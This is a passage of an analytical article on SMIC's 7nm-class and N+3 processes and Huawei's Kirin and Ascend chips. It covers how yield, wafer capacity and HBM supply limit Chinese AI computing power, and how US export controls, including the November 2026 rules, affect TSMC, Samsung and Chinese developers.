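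Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest core runs at 2.75GHz and does about as much work per clock cycle as Arm's Cortex-X2, a 2021 design. Apple's low-power cores, which handle background tasks, are 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core in integer calculations and draw 1 watt instead of 4.5, so they do more than five times as much work for the same energy. In graphics, the leading Qualcomm and MediaTek chips are about 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as the Kirin.

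SMIC's process only partly explains why Huawei's chips lag. Huawei's designs are also behind, since a core in Apple's M1, launched in 2020 on TSMC's 5nm process, does 35% more work per clock cycle than Huawei's. But a better process would let Huawei run its cores at a lower voltage and add larger caches. The teardown also found only one type of logic cell in the Kirin 9030, with two fins per transistor, while TSMC offers N6 customers a faster cell with three.

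Huawei's newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in September 2026, fits more transistors into the same area by bonding two dies face to face. The Chinese review channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice one open and identified the upper die as N+3 and the lower as N+2, according to Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes were used. Huawei says density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, TechNode (2026) reported, but it counts the transistors in both layers and the area of only one. Its starting figure of 155 million is also much higher than the 113 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculated for N+3.

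The research firm Bernstein estimates that the stacking cut Huawei's gap with Apple in phone chips from about four years to three (IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026)).

### How far behind TSMC

SMIC was four years behind TSMC at 14nm, and the gap has since widened. TSMC began volume production at 7nm in 2018, about three years before SMIC's mining chip and about five years before SMIC's first full phone processor. TSMC reached 5nm in 2020, and by December 2026, more than six years later, no teardown had found a SMIC chip to match it.

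TSMC's first 7nm process did not use EUV either, so the lack of EUV cannot explain the delay at 7nm. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC made more than 100,000 wafers a month on that process using ASML's NXT:1980i lithography machines. SMIC could buy the same model. Engineers therefore knew that 7nm was possible without EUV well before the MinerVa chip appeared, and SMIC had many people from TSMC who understood how to do it.

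TSMC, Samsung and Intel all use EUV at 5nm, so SMIC has to work out for itself how to make chips at that level without it. The refusal to sell SMIC EUV machines probably holds it back most here.

Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, another Chinese chipmaker, because the government told SMIC to.

### What could follow N+3

Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC has at least two more steps available, which they call N+4 and N+5. They projected both from measurements of N+3, and SMIC has announced neither.

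| | N+3, measured | N+4, projected | N+5, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell height | 228nm | 198nm | 170nm |
| Gate pitch | 57nm | 54nm | 53nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | 113.4 | 137.8 | 163.6 |

N+4 would be about as dense as TSMC's 5nm process of 2020. To reach that density, SMIC would have to shorten its cells by removing one of the five M0 wires running through each, which leaves designers less room for connections. It would also have to halve the spacing between the two types of transistor in a cell. The M2 pitch would shrink to about 35nm, which requires quadruple patterning. M1 would probably need it too, unless SMIC spaced those wires further apart and accepted less flexible wiring. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own, but expect the combination to take longer and cost more than the move from N+2 to N+3.

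For N+5, SMIC would have to move power wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done. The wires on the front could then be spaced slightly farther apart, which would make the lithography easier. But SMIC would have to thin each wafer, line up new patterns on the back with transistors on the front, and connect the two without damaging either. The result would be about as dense as the faster, less compact version of Intel's 18A, but would cost much more. Ahmad and Wagner expect shrinking beyond N+5 to become increasingly unattractive compared with stacking dies.

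## Huawei's Ascend AI chips and the limits on Chinese computing power

Huawei has a larger share of China's AI chip market than any other Chinese designer. The dies in its Ascend chips are about three to five times as large as a phone processor, so defects at SMIC ruin a far larger share of them. But Huawei did not depend on SMIC alone in 2024 and 2025, because it had obtained a large stock of Ascend dies from TSMC.

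### Who made the Ascend dies

TSMC made the original Ascend 910 until the 2020 US rules. Huawei followed it with the 910B and then the 910C, which joins two 910B dies in one package. TechPowerUp (2025) links the 910B to SMIC's first 7nm-class process and the 910C to its second.

SMIC was not the only supplier. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI product and found a TSMC die in its 910B processor. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer tied to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the case to the US Commerce Department. Sophgo and Bitmain denied doing any business with Huawei, according to Asia Times.

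Estimates of how many dies Huawei got this way have risen. In 2024 SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* described the volume as fairly low compared with SMIC's production of the 910B. Government officials later told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, puts the figure at more than 2.9 million.

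TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that these were the same die as in 2024 and that it had since stopped making and selling that die.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The chips from both years would contain about two million dies. The TSMC stock could in principle have supplied all of them, so Huawei's shipments in these years are a poor guide to what SMIC can produce.

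### How Washington closed the TSMC route

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7nm or finer to Chinese customers, according to The Star's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of chips for AI to China* (2024). The department issued the order by letter, which is quicker than writing a rule but applies only to the company that receives it.

A January 2025 US rule required foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains. They could overcome the presumption if the US government had approved the chip's designer, but no mainland Chinese company is on the list of approved designers.

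But a foundry could also show that a chip fell below the US limits by checking its computing power and other characteristics. Some Chinese AI designers still had access to TSMC's 7nm process through this or similar arrangements until November 2026, a source told Reuters (The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, 2026).

On 19 November 2026 BIS removed that option for Chinese designers. TSMC then halted affected orders at 16nm and below unless the customer had a US licence. The company told Chinese designers they could generally still use its 28nm and 40nm processes, but not with high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, both of which leading AI chips need. It will also check orders placed through foreign subsidiaries and intermediaries.

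Samsung paused some shipments too. Its Chinese customers include ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit Kunlun, according to a Financial Times report cited by Park (2026) in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. The rule also affects phone chips. An industry source thought that Washington would probably license those chips but that the delays could disrupt production.

The rule could make SMIC's capacity scarcer, because chip designers that lose access to TSMC and Samsung have few alternatives to SMIC. Patel and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that Xiaomi and Oppo could get phone chips from TSMC, which left SMIC more capacity to make AI chips.

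### How yield limits output

A simple model gives the share of dies with no defects:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Epoch AI works through an example in which a Kirin phone die of 137 square millimetres yields 70%. That figure is an assumption, and it implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same defect density gives these results for larger dies on a 300mm wafer:

| Die | Area | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
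|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 70% | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% | about 14 |
| Near the largest a machine can print | 800 mm² | 12% | about 8 |

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, has two 400mm² dies. One wafer provides enough dies for 25 chips, so making a million chips a year would take about 3,300 wafers a month. Making a million 910Cs a year would take roughly 12,000 wafers a month.

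This is probably why Huawei moved to smaller dies as its stock of TSMC-made dies ran down. The 950 is weaker than the 910C. It has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, while Epoch AI's totals imply that the 910C has about 80%. But under these assumptions, SMIC gets more than twice as much computing power from each wafer by making 950s instead of 910Cs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* suggests the drop in performance could mean SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in volume.

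Reported yields vary widely. Chinese sources told SemiAnalysis in 2023 of a defect rate of 0.14 per square centimetre, which would mean yields of 57% for a 950 die and 39% for a 910C die. Cambricon, a Chinese rival to Huawei, reportedly got a yield of only about 20% from SMIC on its best AI chips. At the defect density in the table, the model gives a 20% yield for a die of about 620mm², so the Cambricon figure is compatible with the 70% assumption if Cambricon's dies are about that large. The 950 uses N+3, which may have more defects than SMIC's older processes. At a 20% yield, a million 950s would take nearly 6,000 wafers a month.

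Packaging causes further losses. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived it, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. If the same were true of the 950, the number of wafers needed would rise from 3,300 to 4,400. But a designer can often switch off a faulty part of a large die and sell the rest, which the simple model leaves out.

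### How many advanced wafers SMIC can make

SMIC does not publish its capacity for 7nm-class chips, and outside estimates differ widely. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. Nikkei's sources said that all of China made fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month in early 2026, with a target of 100,000. Some of the gap may be the difference between capacity and output, since a fab can have equipment installed well before it produces at full rate, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

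SMIC originally planned for 35,000 wafers a month at SMIC South. If SemiAnalysis is right, SMIC has expanded beyond that plan or makes advanced chips at other sites as well.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. By the arithmetic above, these chips would need about 3,600 wafers a month before packaging losses. That is a small share of SemiAnalysis's estimate but almost a fifth of Nikkei's.

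Phones use much of SMIC's remaining capacity. Making 10 million phones a year with a 137mm² processor would take about 2,600 wafers a month, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. Its newest phone chip bonds two dies together, so it needs even more silicon. Phone dies are also better business for SMIC, and Patel and colleagues say this is why SMIC gave Ascend a relatively low share of its capacity in 2025.

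Other AI chip designers also want SMIC's wafers, including Cambricon, whose chips are popular with ByteDance. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) counts 15 companies competing for them.

Huawei is trying to reduce its dependence on SMIC by building a network of factories. It bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion, 27% more than in 2023, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer. It also created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Patel and colleagues cite reports that the factories could together outproduce SMIC by 2026, but in September 2025 SMIC was still making all the Huawei chips produced in volume in China.

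The reported licensing of N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong could create another source of chips, but Hua Hong would still need equipment and time to reach a good yield.

### Is the bottleneck wafers or memory?

An AI chip needs memory as well as logic dies. To generate text, a processor has to read a model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and it sits idle when the memory is too slow. Most leading AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the US supply HBM to Nvidia. China's main producer, CXMT, is only beginning to make it in volume.

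Liang and Li call SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity a more immediate constraint on China than chip design. The market research firm TrendForce also considers SMIC's wafer supply a constraint. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI think high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the bottleneck.

Huawei relied on foreign HBM in 2025. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between 2 December 2024, when the US announced controls, and 31 December, when it required full compliance. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired a total of 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each. They expected CXMT to make only about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They wrote that Huawei would be unable to make even a million Ascends that year without more foreign HBM.

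Huawei seems to have avoided that limit by changing the product. The 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR probably uses slower, cheaper memory that CXMT can already make in large quantities. Huawei designed the 950PR for "prefill", the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory traffic. The 950DT uses faster memory and suits "decode", the stage in which the model writes its answer.

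Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by adding up the memory available for each chip:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller maker, XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

The total is 1.5 million chips, the same number The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship. The smuggling figures are the weakest part, since Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products and calls them highly speculative.

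Epoch AI then converts the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak computing speed by an H100's. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's is 23 million, from 5.9 million chips, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share is only 6%. The real gap is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature and uses less of each chip's peak speed. These figures don't measure the gap between China and the US, because Nvidia sells some of its chips to Chinese companies and Huawei is not China's only chip designer.

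There is a strong case that HBM is Huawei's bottleneck. Huawei would have little reason to build half of its 2026 chips around slower memory if it could get enough HBM. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography tools or TSMC. Still, SemiAnalysis's claim that SMIC has spare capacity rests on its own high estimate. If Nikkei's sources are right, SMIC has much less room, and smaller designers without Huawei's influence could run out of wafers first. Using slower memory also increases demand for SMIC's dies, because each additional 950PR needs two good ones.

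As CXMT expands, memory should limit Huawei less, and the performance of its chips, which depends on SMIC's process, will matter more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as China can make for Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China makes for Huawei would raise that share to only about 11%.

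### Stacking logic dies

Huawei plans to stack the logic dies in its AI chips, a method it calls LogicFolding and used in its 2026 phone chip. It plans the first stacked Ascend, the 990, for 2030. By 2031 it wants to match the transistor density of a 1.4nm process while using 5nm-class dies. China has experience in chip packaging, and US export rules do not cover most of the tools that bond the dies.

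Stacking makes the yield problem worse because both dies have to work. In the example above, about half of the stacks of two phone dies would work, but only 1% to 2% of the stacks of two 800mm² dies would. A manufacturer can avoid much of this loss by testing dies first and stacking only the good ones. It can't do that if it bonds whole wafers together before cutting them, and Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mostly on machines that bond whole wafers. Large AI chips also produce hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 watts for a phone chip.

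Nvidia, meanwhile, reportedly plans to stack dies in its Feynman chips in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6nm-class process.

### What this means for Chinese AI developers

Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, trained on the H800, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 rules. It later tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also report that the attempt delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek served its existing models to users mostly on Western chips.

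Since January 2026, developers have had a better chance of buying some of these chips legally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China. One condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the US (Federal Register, 2026).

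Chinese companies have also rented chips in foreign data centres, a practice the November 2026 rule restricts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train leading models. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, so ByteDance and similar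 companies can keep using foreign chips for part of their business.

The rule has already affected some plans. Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Tencent expects a delay to its Hunyuan model, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026). The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. Moonshot has an interest in looser rules, but its forecast suggests that it does not think Ascend chips could quickly replace Nvidia's.

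Supporters of export controls argue that total computing power matters most and that the controls clearly limit it. The Council on Foreign Relations used deliberately generous assumptions of two million Huawei chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and concluded that even these quantities would not make up for the chips' lower quality. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the dies that China could produce. This figure is best read as an upper limit because it relies on their high estimate of SMIC's capacity.

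Critics reply that Chinese developers can do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million became the best-known example. But Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House committee that the figure covered only the final training run, not the hundreds of earlier experiments or the cost of serving users. American companies can also copy efficient methods and run them on far more chips.

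Huawei can partly make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans to ship a system with up to 8,192. This approach works best when the software can keep most communication between neighbouring chips. It also uses more power and requires more chips, which Huawei has in short supply.

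The controls may help Huawei most by giving it customers. Nvidia's software became so good partly because leading AI companies used it, found faults and pressed for improvements. Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips now have a reason to do the same with Huawei's software, and Epoch AI thinks this could make it competitive in time. The shortage could also help other Chinese chip designers. Alibaba, for example, is using more of its own AI chips, but as Chinese designers lose access to foreign foundries, those chips will increasingly need the same SMIC wafers and Chinese HBM as Huawei's.
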